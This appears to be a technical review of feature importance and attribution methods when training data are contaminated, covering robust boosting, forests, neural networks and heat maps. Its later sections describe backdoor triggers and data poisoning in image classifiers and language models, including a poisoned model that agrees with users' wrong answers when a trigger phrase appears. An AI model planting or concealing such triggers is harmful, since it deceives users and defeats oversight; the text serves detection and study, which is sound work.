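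The coefficients β are even less informative when the curve g is unknown. Doubling β and stretching g to match gives the same predictions, so only the relative sizes of the coefficients are meaningful. Reversing the sign of β and mirroring g also leaves the predictions unchanged. A single-index fit can therefore identify a gene as relevant, but the fitted curve also helps determine whether more activity raises or lowers the response.

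Outliers also become harder to recognise. Soale and colleagues fitted their model to 71 bacterial samples with 4,088 genes and found a nearly straight relationship between the score and vitamin B2 production, except in three samples. Under a linear model, those three would look suspect. If the curve can bend, they could equally be correct measurements from a part of the range with few other samples. Only new samples or a check of the laboratory records could show whether they are errors.

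## Trees, boosting and neural networks fitted to contaminated data

Decision trees and neural networks don't have a single coefficient for each feature, because a tree can use a feature in one branch but not another, and a feature's effect in a network passes through many weights. The analyst therefore fits the model first and then computes an importance score for each feature, often on separate validation rows. Contaminated rows can distort both the fitted model and the calculation of the scores.

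Suppose a model fits the clean data well. Nine of ten validation rows have a residual of 1, and the tenth has a residual of 30 because its recorded response is wrong. Shuffling a useful feature raises each of the nine residuals from 1 to 2. The model also makes slight use of an irrelevant feature, and shuffling it changes only the bad row's residual, from 30 to 31. The table gives the root-mean-square error in each case.

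| Feature shuffled | All ten rows | Worst tenth trimmed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.53 | 1 |
| Useful | 9.67 | 2 |
| Irrelevant | 9.85 | 1 |

With all ten rows, the useful feature has an importance of 0.14 and the irrelevant one 0.31, so the ranking is wrong even though the fit is sound. Trimming the worst tenth of the rows changes the importances to 1 and 0, respectively.

A robust error measure can't correct a bad fit. If bad training rows have led the model to ignore a relevant feature, shuffling that feature changes no predictions, so its permutation importance is zero however the analyst measures error.

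### Robust boosting

Boosting adds up many small trees, fitting each new tree to the direction in which every row's prediction should move to reduce the loss. With squared loss, that direction is the residual, so a few huge residuals can determine the next tree. The Huber loss limits their influence, but its cut-off has to match the noise level. Earlier methods re-estimated that level from the residuals at every step. The first residuals are large because the model has barely begun to fit, so the cut-off starts too high and the loss treats outliers as ordinary rows.

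Ju and Salibián-Barrera (2020), in *Robust Boosting for Regression Problems*, avoid the problem with a method called RRBoost:

1. Fit one regression tree with absolute loss as a starting point.
2. Add small trees that reduce σ̂, a robust estimate of the spread of the residuals rᵢ. It is the value of σ that solves (1/n) Σᵢ ρ(rᵢ/σ) = 1/2. Here ρ is Tukey's bisquare function, which equals 1 − (1 − (u/c)²)³ when |u| ≤ c and 1 otherwise, with c = 1.547.
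3. Keep σ̂ fixed and add more trees that reduce Σᵢ ρ(rᵢ/σ̂), now with c = 4.685.

A single row adds at most 1/n to the average in step 2, so σ̂ stays finite as long as fewer than half of the rows are bad. In step 3, a row with a residual beyond 4.685σ̂ does not pull the fit toward it, because ρ is flat there. The same is true of good rows that start far from the fit, so the starting tree matters.

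Step 3 makes the fit more precise, as the refit in an MM-estimator does for linear models. In a simulation with clean data, the prediction error was 1.61 after step 2 and 1.01 after step 3, compared with 1.00 for ordinary boosting. A validation set, scored with the same bounded function, determines when each stage stops, and the analyst does not have to guess the number of bad rows.

To measure a feature's importance, Ju and Salibián-Barrera drop validation rows whose residuals lie more than three median absolute deviations from the median residual. They then compare the root-mean-square error of the remaining rows before and after shuffling the feature. This rule would not work in the ten-row example because nine of the residuals are identical, which is rare in real data and makes the median absolute deviation zero. The example therefore trims a fixed share of rows instead.

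One simulation used 300 training rows and 200 validation rows, and the response depended on 5 of 400 features. Both sets included contaminated responses, which were about 20 noise standard deviations too high. The table gives the average share of the five relevant features that ranked in the top five.

| Boosting method | No outliers | 10% outliers | 20% outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | 96% | 33% | 28% |
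| Huber loss, cut-off at the 90th percentile of residuals | 97% | 51% | 29% |
| Huber loss, cut-off from the median absolute deviation | 95% | 83% | 57% |
| Absolute loss | 91% | 79% | 65% |
| RRBoost | 99% | 100% | 99% |

All five methods used the trimmed importance measure, so the 28% for squared loss shows that this measure helps little when the fit is not robust. The percentile cut-off fails at 20% contamination because the largest tenth of the residuals then consists of outliers, so the cut-off falls among them. Ju and Salibián-Barrera did not report RRBoost with untrimmed importance, so it is unclear how much trimming contributed to its success.

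An easier problem had 10 independent features, five of them relevant. With 20% outliers, RRBoost found all five relevant features, absolute loss found 99% of them, and squared loss found 31%, fewer than the 50% expected from random guessing. Squared loss may have done worse than chance because shuffling a feature the model has learned to misuse can reduce the trimmed error, which ranks that feature below one the model ignores.

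These simulations corrupted only the responses. Extreme feature values should do less harm to trees than to linear models, because a split depends only on which side of a cut-off a value falls on. Swapped or noisy feature values could still hide a relevant feature.

On five real datasets with added outliers, RRBoost's top features often overlapped with those from the original data. But the boosting methods ranked the features differently, and the true ranking is unknown.

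### When trimming hides a real effect

Trimming can remove the evidence for a feature that matters only in a small group. Suppose a gene variant occurs in 5 of 100 validation rows and raises the response by 20, and a correct model has residuals of about 1. Shuffling the variant's column typically moves the variant to five other rows, so ten predictions are wrong by about 20. The root-mean-square error rises from 1 to about 6.4. If the analyst trims the worst tenth again after shuffling, all ten rows are removed and the variant's measured importance is about zero. Ju and Salibián-Barrera choose which rows to keep before shuffling and use the same rows afterwards, so the error still reflects the variant's effect.

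This works only if the model has learned the effect. Otherwise, the five rows already have residuals of about 20, and the rule discards them as outliers. A robust fit can cause this failure because an effect of 20 noise standard deviations lies far beyond the cut-off in both boosting stages. The starting tree could still capture the group, but in the simulations it required at least 10 rows per node, so a group with fewer than 10 rows could not have its own node.

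The danger of trimming away a real effect is greatest when the effect occurs in a small group and is large compared with the noise. An analyst can check whether the discarded rows share an unusual feature value, and compare the importance scores with and without trimming. If a feature matters only in the discarded rows, new measurements from that group are the best way to tell a real effect from an error.

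### Random forests with wrong labels and planted outliers

A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each grown on a random resample of the rows. Its usual importance score, mean decrease in impurity (MDI), adds up how much the splits on a feature reduce the error on the training responses. One bad row can shift this score while leaving nearly all predictions unchanged.

In a dataset of 100 rows, x₁ is 1 in half and −1 in the other half, and y = 2x₁ except for one response that was changed from 2 to 12. A regression tree splits on x₁ first, which reduces the total squared error from 539 to 98. If the altered row has the largest value of an irrelevant feature x₂, a split on x₂ isolates that row and removes the remaining error. So x₂ receives 18% of the importance because of one row. The tree still predicts 2 or −2 for almost every new input, and the permutation importance of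 x₂ on clean validation rows is close to zero.

*Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (2023) proves that a feature's mean decrease in impurity (MDI) in a regression tree is proportional to the R² of a least-squares regression on that feature's splits. MDI is therefore sensitive to outliers, as least squares is. The paper's alternative, MDI+, keeps the trees but replaces this regression with a penalised one, adds the original feature as a predictor, and scores each row with a model fitted without that row. The analyst can choose a robust regression and a robust error measure for these steps.

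One experiment used real readings of 1,000 genes from 472 cancer cell lines, with simulated yes-or-no labels that depended on a few of the genes. The researchers flipped 0%, 5%, 15% or 25% of the labels and measured how reliably each importance score ranked relevant genes above irrelevant ones. In most settings, MDI+ did more than 10% better than MDI, permutation importance and TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for trees.

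A second experiment planted a false pattern. The researchers picked an irrelevant feature and replaced the responses in up to 5% of the rows, those with the feature's highest and lowest values. The new responses were near −10 or −25 where the feature was high and near 10 or 25 where it was low. In one version, the true signal ranged from 0 to 3, so its variance was at most 2.25. Replacing 5% of responses with values near ±25 adds about 31 to the variance, and a score based on squared error attributes that variance to the irrelevant feature. MDI+ with a Huber-type regression and Huber loss lost much less accuracy than the other scores, including MDI+ with ordinary ridge regression. However, the trees themselves were grown by the usual non-robust method, so outliers could still keep a relevant feature out of the splits and cause it to be missed.

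A forest's predictions can also remain stable under heavy mislabelling. In *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (2026), the predictions of a forest that assigned genetic sequences to viruses began to diverge only when the probability of a wrong label reached about 0.75. The experiment did not compare feature rankings, and stable predictions are weak evidence about a forest's importance scores.

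Some methods described as noise-robust address noise other than data contamination. *Truncated Out-of-Bag Probability Gain* (Oh, 2026) describes a method that selects features for small forests one at a time. It scores each candidate by the average increase in the predicted probability of the true class, counting every decrease as zero. For rows that the candidate does not affect, ignoring decreases in this way removes about two-thirds of the variance caused by using few trees. In simulations with 10 relevant features among 50 and one class 20 times as common as the other, the method found 9.4 relevant features, compared with 7.8 when decreases were counted too.

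Ignoring decreases can also hide the harm a feature does. Oh gives the example of a feature that raises the probability by 0.10 in 30% of rows and lowers it by 0.10 in the other 70%. This feature scores 0.03, so it ranks above one that raises the probability by 0.02 in every row. In contaminated data, a feature that explains the planted rows could therefore get full credit for them and no penalty for the errors it causes in clean rows, though Oh did not test corrupted labels.

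### Trimmed and bounded losses for neural networks

An outlier shifts a linear fit as a whole but can make a neural network oscillate wildly near that point, as Beliakov, Kelarev and Yearwood (2011) observed in *Robust artificial neural networks and outlier detection. Technical report*. *How do noise tails impact on deep ReLU networks?* (2022) shows that deep networks can fit outliers in a highly non-smooth way, and that a Huber loss with a suitable cut-off improves predictions when the noise has heavy tails.

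Analysts can also train networks with a trimmed loss or a bounded one such as Tukey's bisquare. Beliakov and colleagues used a trimmed loss to find outliers, removed them, and then trained the network as usual. In one test, half of the 500 rows were outliers with responses near 10,000, and the data had one feature and no other noise. The error on clean test data was 0.015, compared with 3,671 for ordinary training on all the rows. The search took 1,000 to 10,000 times as long as ordinary training. Outliers this extreme are also easy to find by other means.

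Plain trimming also removed valid points near a sharp peak or dip in the true curve, so the fitted curve missed that peak or dip. Beliakov and colleagues largely solved this instance of the small-group problem by adding a penalty for each row removed.

Werner (2022) proved in *Global quantitative robustness of regression feed-forward neural networks* that a network trained using only the h smallest gradients has a breakdown point of (n − h + 1)/n for corrupt responses. Sparse least trimmed squares has the same breakdown point. For the Huber loss without trimming, Werner gives a breakdown point of 1/n, arguing that a bad row pulls on the weights in every round of training.

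That argument overlooks the effect of the good rows on the fit. If the model is a single constant and the responses are nine zeros and one enormous value, the Huber fit is k/9, where k is the cut-off, because the gradients from the good rows cancel the gradient from the bad row there. Werner's conclusion is more convincing for a network flexible enough to fit every row exactly. Such a network can produce a spike at the bad row without raising the error anywhere else, so the good rows do not prevent it from fitting the bad one.

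Werner then ran simulations with 150 to 1,000 training rows and 5 to 50 features. Werner contaminated 10%, 25% or 40% of the responses, the rows' feature values, or single cells, and measured prediction error on clean test data, how many networks finished training, and how long they took.

Trimming 25% or 50% of the rows generally worked well, although heavy trimming sometimes harmed the fit on clean data. The Huber loss did well when the responses were rescaled to between 0 and 1 and the network's hidden units had bounded outputs. Bounded hidden units also limited the damage from corrupt features, but not from corrupt responses.

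Tukey's loss, which RRBoost uses successfully, often failed here. In some difficult settings, every row's residual exceeded the cut-off after one or two rounds, so no row influenced the fit and training stopped. This is probably because these networks had no robust starting fit and used a fixed cut-off, whereas RRBoost starts from a robust tree and scales the cut-off to the residuals.

Werner did not measure feature importance. A trimmed network with low test error may still rely on an irrelevant feature that is correlated with a relevant one.

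### Memorised errors and planted shortcuts

How bad rows affect a flexible model's importance scores depends largely on whether those rows share a pattern. If the errors are scattered, a network can fit each one separately, like the tree that isolated the altered row. Predictions elsewhere may hardly change, in which case permutation importance on clean rows hardly changes either. Scores computed on the training rows are less reliable because they also reflect the features the network used to memorise the errors.

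If the bad rows share a pattern, the network can fit them all with a single rule and use it as a shortcut, as happened with the planted pixel in the handwritten digits. Validation rows from the same source also contain the pattern, so the shortcut looks useful on them. Trusted rows may not contain it at all, which can leave the feature constant. Shuffling a constant column changes nothing, so zero importance on those rows does not show that the model ignores the feature.

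Once a network has learned the shortcut, the planted rows have small losses, so trimming keeps them and may drop clean rows instead, as it can in linear regression.

### Networks that select their own inputs

Some networks select features during training, which gives them an estimated support even without coefficients. LassoNet adds a linear model to a neural network, so its prediction is θ'x + f(x). For each feature j, it penalises the size of the linear coefficients θⱼ and requires

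max |Wⱼ| ≤ M‖θⱼ‖

where Wⱼ contains the weights from feature j to the network's first layer and M is a constant. If the penalty sets θⱼ to zero, the feature drops out of the whole model.

*Adversarial LassoNet* adds a second loss computed on slightly altered inputs, on the assumption that features spuriously linked to the response are more sensitive to such changes. The test closest to a planted shortcut used ColoredMNIST, digit images in which colour is a misleading clue to the label. Compared with ordinary LassoNet, the method improved accuracy under a changed colour pattern by 4.4% and the reproducibility of the selected features by 6.3%, while selecting nearly the same number of features.

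Test accuracy improved by 5.3% in a dataset of 87 samples from lung cancer screening, each with 1,264 spectral measurements. The test set held a fifth of the samples, so the improvement amounts to about one more sample classified correctly.

A network trained with this method could still rely on a planted shortcut that is strong enough to survive small changes to the input, because the added loss would not penalize it.

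### Missing guarantees and unstable rankings

The evidence about feature selection in robust boosting, MDI+ and Adversarial LassoNet comes from experiments. None of the three has a published guarantee, like those for sparse linear models, that it recovers the right features at a stated level of contamination. Werner's breakdown result bounds the size of a network's weights, and the theory for Adversarial LassoNet concerns how evenly the training gradients are spread, so neither establishes which features are relevant.

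Prediction error is a poor substitute for such a guarantee. In the 400-feature boosting simulation, replacing Gaussian noise with skewed noise raised the error of ordinary boosting by 20% but cut the share of relevant features it found from 96% to 68%. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) points out that even when importance scores become more accurate, they may not separate relevant from irrelevant features any better. In its experiments with forests and small neural networks, averaging several models before computing importance improved both accuracy and separation, but those experiments were not about contamination.

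SHAP rankings also change for reasons unrelated to bad rows. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that the order of 23% of feature pairs was unstable across 50 models trained on the same data with different random seeds, even with a fixed test set. In *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025), adding columns of noise to biological data changed the rankings of the original features, and the amount of change depended on the sizes of the network's layers.

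An analyst who suspects contamination should retrain the model with several seeds before removing any rows. If dropping the suspect rows changes the feature ranking no more than a new seed does, the change is not evidence that those rows were responsible. If the change is clearly larger, dropping equally many randomly chosen rows that look clean helps separate the effect of the suspect rows from the effect of having less data.

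## Explaining a network already trained on contaminated data

Analysts often have to explain a network they cannot retrain, because a vendor supplied it or the training data no longer exist. They most need to know whether the network relies on something it should not, such as a planted pixel. An explanation reveals this only if the attribution method gives that feature a high score and the person reading the scores notices it. The method should also give the feature a low score when the network ignores it, since otherwise a high score is weak evidence that the network relies on it.

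Most of the research uses images, where the scores form a heat map laid over the picture.

### Heat maps can reveal a misleading background

The best evidence that attribution can work comes from the classifier that Adebayo and colleagues trained on images of birds against sky and dogs against bamboo forest. They made heat maps for 190 images with each of 15 methods, including gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP. They compared each heat map with a mask showing where the credit should go if the classifier uses only the background.

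To measure the match, they used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch. For patches 1 and 2, it is

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c)(2σ₁₂ + d) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c)(σ₁² + σ₂² + d))

Here μ is a patch's mean brightness, σ² its variance and σ₁₂ the covariance between the patches. The small constants c and d prevent division by zero. Without them, a patch with the pixels (0, 0, 1, 1) scores 1 against an identical patch, 0 against (0, 1, 0, 1) and −1 against (1, 1, 0, 0).

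A strict mask gave full credit to every background pixel and none to the animal. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, and the other two scored below 0.08. A relaxed mask weighted the background by the heat map the same method produced for the background alone. Against this mask, all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. Random heat maps scored about 0.000003.

The relaxed mask is easy to match because it comes partly from the method under test. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of an image, scored 0.98 against the relaxed mask and 0.075 against the strict one. Still, the high scores show that the heat map assigned little importance to the animal and that adding the animal hardly changed the rest of the map.

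### Flipped labels leave no mark on the picture

The same methods failed on another kind of contamination. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels, labelling some birds as dogs and vice versa. For each mislabelled image, they compared the network's heat map with one from a network trained with the correct label. The two maps looked alike for every method, with SSIM scores between 0.73 and 0.99. Test accuracy was 88%, compared with 94% for a network trained on clean labels, so checking accuracy gave more warning of the contamination than the heat maps did.

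The two results differ because an attribution method can only highlight pixels. The sky is in all the bird pictures, so the network learns a rule about it, and the method can highlight the pixels that the rule uses. A flipped label adds no pixels to highlight, and a network that has memorised one particular bird as a dog may still recognise it by its beak and feathers.

Part of the similarity is exact for the gradient maps in this study, which are identical whichever class the analyst asks about. The network has only two classes, so the probability of a dog is 1 minus the probability of a bird. The two gradients therefore have the same size and opposite signs, and the maps show only absolute values.

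A swapped tissue sample is an error of the same type, so an attribution for that sample could look entirely normal.

### People relied on the predictions

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people, most with some machine learning experience, to act as quality testers for a company that sells image classifiers. The networks in this part of the study identified ten dog breeds. Participants saw pictures, predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. The table gives the median ratings. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

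| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained with one background per breed | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on random labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants firmly rejected the network trained entirely on random labels, but mostly because its predictions were wrong. This result doesn't show that people would notice a problem with a network that had only 10% of its training labels flipped.

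The network that had learned the backgrounds was a harder test, because participants saw it with pictures on which it could predict correctly for the wrong reason. Most participants said the heat map did not highlight the part they expected, yet some still recommended the network. With integrated gradients, the mean rating was 3.05 for this network and 2.81 for the sound one, so those heat maps did not help people tell the networks apart.

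Most people can tell when a dog has been misidentified. The researchers caution that people may behave differently in tasks where they cannot judge the predictions themselves, and gene-expression data are one example.

### When nobody knows what to look for

In the test with birds and dogs, the researchers knew that the background was the problem. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help an analyst who doesn't know what the problem is. They used X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital's text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images for one class.

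To confirm that a network relied on the added signal, they inserted it into images the network had assigned to other classes and measured the share of predictions that switched to the class associated with the signal. They treated a network as defective if this share was above 85%, and as normal if it was below 10% for every signal and class.

The table gives SSIM scores for the tag. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that passes only positive signals back through the network.

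| Images | Comparison | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands with tag | Defective network's map and the tag | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands with tag | Normal network's map and the tag | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Hands without tag | Maps from the two networks | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Dogs with tag | Defective network's map and the tag | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
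| Dogs with tag | Normal network's map and the tag | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Dogs without tag | Maps from the two networks | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

In the dog photographs, the heat maps highlighted the tag about equally well whether or not the network relied on it. The gradient matched the tag slightly better for the normal network. A highlighted tag is poor evidence of a defect unless the analyst knows how often the method highlights tags in normal networks.

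Guided backpropagation was the best at finding the tag but also among the most prone to false alarms. A likely reason is that its maps seem to depend more on the picture than on what the network has learned. In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights in a network's upper layers with random ones, and the maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed.

On images without the tag, the gradient and integrated gradients produced rather different maps for the two networks. As a rule of thumb, the researchers treat an SSIM between 0.2 and 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. But an analyst who has only one trained network has no clean version to compare it with. Maps of these images also can't highlight the tag, because the images don't contain it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may still help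 to detect unknown signals, and proposes a measure that works for every type of explanation. However, a person looking at a heat map may not notice a difference that a program can measure.

Reliance on the blurred background was harder to detect. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed it, even when the researchers knew where to look.

They also ran a study with 200 people and warned only some of them about possible misleading signals. Without explanations, the median rating of the defective network was 4 out of 5. With SmoothGrad it was 3, whether or not participants had received the warning. The only group that clearly rejected the network, with a median of 2, had received the warning and saw scores for named concepts, such as the tag, instead of heat maps.

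### Planted triggers as an answer key

A backdoor trigger lets researchers test attribution methods against a known right answer, which they usually lack. If adding the trigger changes a network's prediction from the correct class to the attacker's, a good heat map should highlight the trigger.

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, planted triggers in 36 image classifiers and tested seven attribution methods on 100 photographs. They drew a box around the highlighted area and calculated two scores. The overlap is the area the box shares with the trigger, divided by the area the two cover together. The recovery rate is the share of photographs that the network classifies correctly after the pixels inside the box are restored to their original values.

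A method can have a high recovery rate but a low overlap with the trigger. Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from a network's last convolutional layer, had a recovery rate of 100% and an average overlap of 0.16 in one network with a 20 × 20 pixel trigger. A 50 × 50 pixel box around the trigger would give the same scores, because it contains the whole trigger but the trigger fills only 400 of its 2,500 pixels.

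LIME had the best recovery rate in 8 of the 18 networks with one target class and 14 of the 18 with several. No method was consistently best on overlap. Larger triggers were harder to remove. In one network, LIME's recovery rate fell from 98% to 60% as the trigger grew from 20 to 60 pixels wide. In some cases the box covered nearly the whole trigger, but the few remaining pixels still caused the wrong prediction.

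Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, object that this design does not guarantee that the trigger alone changed the prediction. They set four conditions for a fair benchmark:

- The network stays the same throughout. Tests that delete the highlighted pixels and then retrain break this condition.
- The test images resemble the training images. Tests that blank out pixels break this one.
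- The researchers know the right attribution.
- The score responds to small changes in the heat map.

The BackX benchmark takes an image with a trigger, replaces the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest with the same pixels from a clean copy, and measures the network's raw scores for the attacker's class and the true class. Suppose the score for the attacker's class is 10 with the trigger, 2 without it and 4 after the replacement. A quarter of the trigger's effect remains, because (4 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.25. If the score for the true class is 3 with the trigger, 9 without it and 6 after the replacement, the replacement has restored half of the drop. All nine attribution methods were better at lowering the attacker's class score than at restoring the true class score.

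Gradient methods tended to get the best results, while integrated gradients and its variants were more consistent across the three sets of images. Grad-CAM and a related method, FullGrad, generally did worse on visible triggers because their maps are coarse. Grad-CAM did better when combined with a finer gradient map, as Lin and colleagues had also found. The two benchmarks cannot be merged into one ranking because Yang and colleagues left out LIME and SHAP, which they considered computationally demanding and unreliable.

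The settings also affected the results. Gradient methods located triggers better when the analyst used the absolute values of the scores. Both gradient and integration methods located them better when applied to the network's raw output instead of its probabilities. A heat map may therefore miss a trigger because the settings were poorly chosen.

### Triggers are an easier target than most contamination

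A trigger, a small pattern that decides the prediction by itself, is about the easiest contamination for feature attribution to highlight. In many tabular datasets the contamination is more diffuse, as it is in hospital images that all differ slightly. The failure on blurred backgrounds suggests that good results with triggers do not carry over to diffuse contamination.

Some BackX results suggest otherwise. Making a trigger fainter did not make it harder for attribution methods to locate, and the share of poisoned training images had little effect. Methods that score individual pixels also performed well on invisible triggers that differed from image to image. However, Yang and colleagues ran that test only on small images. On larger ones, replacing randomly chosen pixels was enough to disable the invisible triggers, so a good result would have meant little. A program also did all the scoring,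 and a person might not recognise a faint, scattered pattern as a trigger.

A more basic limitation is that the tester in these benchmarks always has an input containing the trigger. Suppose a network's output is

x₁ + 10t₁t₂

where t₁ and t₂ are 1 if the two halves of a trigger are present and 0 otherwise. On a clean input, the gradient for t₁ is 10t₂, which is 0. Integrated gradients with a clean reference also give 0, because t₁ equals its reference value. Shapley values are 0 as well if they fill in unknown features from clean rows, since no combination of features can then switch on the trigger. On an input with the full trigger, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give each half a score of 5.

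The score of 0 is correct for the clean input, so a more exact method would not help. Only an input that contains the trigger can reveal it. If one input in a thousand contains the trigger, a random sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including one, and a sample of about 3,000 raises that chance to 95%.

### Shifts in SHAP scores as a sign of poisoning

An analyst who has no triggered input might still compare the network's attributions with those of a clean model. *Explainable AI Based Diagnosis of Poisoning Attacks in Evolutionary Swarms* tested this on a simulated group of drones. A random forest used the drones' positions to predict how they would form teams, and the researchers poisoned 10% to 40% of its training data with false positions. They compared average SHAP scores over 100 test cases using a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be larger than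 those in another.

| Share of data poisoned | p-value against the clean model |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2574 |
| 30% | 0.0005 |
| 40% | 0.0007 |

The paper describes the difference as significant at each level, but at 20% it was not significant by the usual 0.05 cut-off. It also claims, without a supporting test, that the effects become identifiable above 10%. An attacker who controls a fifth of the training data is a serious threat, so a method that misses this much poison is not a sensitive detector. At 40%, accuracy had fallen from 91% to 63%, so checking accuracy on trusted cases would have revealed the problem without SHAP.

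The choice of test may partly explain this result. The published statistics are consistent with a comparison of 56 values in each group, so the researchers probably compared one average per feature. A Mann–Whitney test ignores which value belongs to which feature. In the eight-row table, contamination changed the lasso coefficients from (1.5, 0) to (0, 1.5). The test would find no difference between those two lists, even though the relevant feature had dropped out of the model. Comparing each feature's score with its earlier score would detect such a swap.

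The buyer of a finished network rarely has even one clean model for such a comparison, let alone several trained with different random seeds.

### Poisoned language models

In language models, the features are usually tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model trained to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Poisoned training examples taught it to agree with the user whenever a certain phrase came before the question. A successful backdoor works almost every time the phrase appears, but the model still answers about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, the same as before the poisoning. Ordinary questions don't contain the trigger phrase, so attributions for them can't reveal it.

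When the trigger is a word that appears in the input, token scores usually expose it. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) trained BERT on poisoned film reviews and found that the trigger tokens received unusually high scores, both in a single review and on average over all the poisoned ones. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern. In one clean review, the word "brilliant" contributed most to the prediction, but when the text contained the trigger "entirely", most of the credit moved to the trigger. An analyst might overlook "entirely" in one review, but would find it suspicious if it ranked first in many.

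*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes triggers that are fixed strings from those that depend on a concept or on sentence structure. Some attacks need no added trigger and affect every input on a chosen topic. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) found that integrated gradients gave no fixed token a dominant score when the trigger was a property of the whole text.

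*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compared detectors on triggers of increasing complexity, from a fixed string to a biography indicating that the user was a software engineer, which could be worded in many ways. Detectors that look for unusual activity inside the model did well on the string once the model had learned it thoroughly, but did worse on the biography. The paper's own detector was nearly perfect on both. These detectors flag suspicious inputs instead of scoring words, so the results are only indirect evidence about token attributions.

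A high score can also show that a model recognises a trigger without showing what causes its response. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models with harmless triggers that make them continue an English text in French or German. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many components, each active only occasionally. For each trigger, they measured how well a component distinguished texts containing it from other texts. They then switched off candidate components to see whether this stopped the change of language, and activated components in texts without a trigger to see whether this caused it.

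The table covers one layer of the larger model, which has 8 billion parameters. It lists the best results for the study's main type of autoencoder when that autoencoder was trained on the same mix of text as the model. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that contain the trigger with the share of triggered texts that the component flags, and a perfect score is 1.

| Trigger for | F1 | Fall in language switching when switched off | Switching when activated |
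|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.946 | 38 percentage points | 95% |
| German | 0.946 | 2 percentage points | 7% |

Each row may combine the best values from different versions of the autoencoder, so it does not necessarily describe a single component. Even so, detection was equally good for both languages, while control was far better for French. Antoun and colleagues suggest that German was harder to control because it made up less than 1% of the training data. Autoencoders trained on text with more triggers reached an F1 of 1 for both languages, and disabling their components reduced switching to French by up to 79 percentage points.

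The same caution applies to scores for words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful only if its scores predict the effect of changing the input and the model can handle the changed input normally. Gradients can fail the first requirement because they describe tiny changes, whereas people want to know the effect of removing a whole word. Methods that mask words can fail the second if the model never saw masked text in training.

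An analyst who has the fine-tuning data can also trace an unwanted answer to particular words in that data, as *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) does.

### Misleading explanations and defensive training

Anyone who controls a network's training can make its explanations misleading. Attackers without that control can sometimes change the heat map by altering an input, and defensive training offers some protection against this. Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, compared several defences for Grad-CAM on small photographs.

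Ordinary adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered images with their correct labels to the training data, worked better than defences designed for explanations. In one test, the attacker tried to impose a chosen false heat map without changing the prediction. The three ordinary adversarial training methods reduced the attacker's success rate to 0%, while two of the specialised defences, ATEX and CRC, failed. Adding altered explanations to the training made it take about six times as long and brought little or no benefit. The protection extended to false heat maps the defender had not anticipated.

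Every defence reduced the network's accuracy on unaltered images by 5 to 22 percentage points. For the three ordinary methods, accuracy fell from about 92% to between 75% and 80%.

These attacks altered images after training, so the results provide little evidence about a network trained on contaminated data. A network with a planted shortcut could have very stable heat maps and still use the shortcut. Defensive training, like refitting, produces a different model from the one that needs explaining.

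### How to check a finished network

1. List possible false signals before looking at any heat maps. Hospital tags, backgrounds, rare phrases and columns from an outside contributor are typical candidates.
2. Insert each one into trusted inputs that lack it, and count how often the prediction switches to one particular class. This is the test that the Adebayo and colleagues study of 2022 used to confirm its defective networks. It measures reliance directly and needs no attribution method.
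3. Compute attributions for inputs that contain the suspected signal, and for the class that it may promote. Repeat this for the same inputs without the signal. If a known sound network is available, run it on the same inputs to estimate how often the method raises a false alarm.
4. Replace the highlighted part with content from a clean copy and see whether the prediction changes. Then replace a random part of the same size. If that changes the prediction about as often, the highlighting has added little.
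5. If there is no suspect, collect inputs from actual use on which the network was confidently wrong, especially if the errors favour one class. Average the scores over these inputs for each word, column or image position. A fixed trigger should keep appearing near the top, even if it is easy to overlook in a single case.
6. Check for wrong labels separately, by reviewing records and measuring accuracy on trusted cases, because a heat map may show no sign of them.

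Most of these steps need trusted inputs, and inserting a signal must leave the rest of the input realistic. This is easy when pasting a text tag into an X-ray. It is harder with genes, because changing one without changing those that normally vary with it can produce a sample unlike any in the training data. The network's response to such a sample may be a poor guide to how it responds to real ones.

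### What a clean-looking heat map leaves open

Even when a heat map highlights only sensible areas, the model may respond to a trigger that none of the inspected inputs contain. The labels may also be wrong, or the attribution method may be unable to detect the signal, as happened with the blurred backgrounds.

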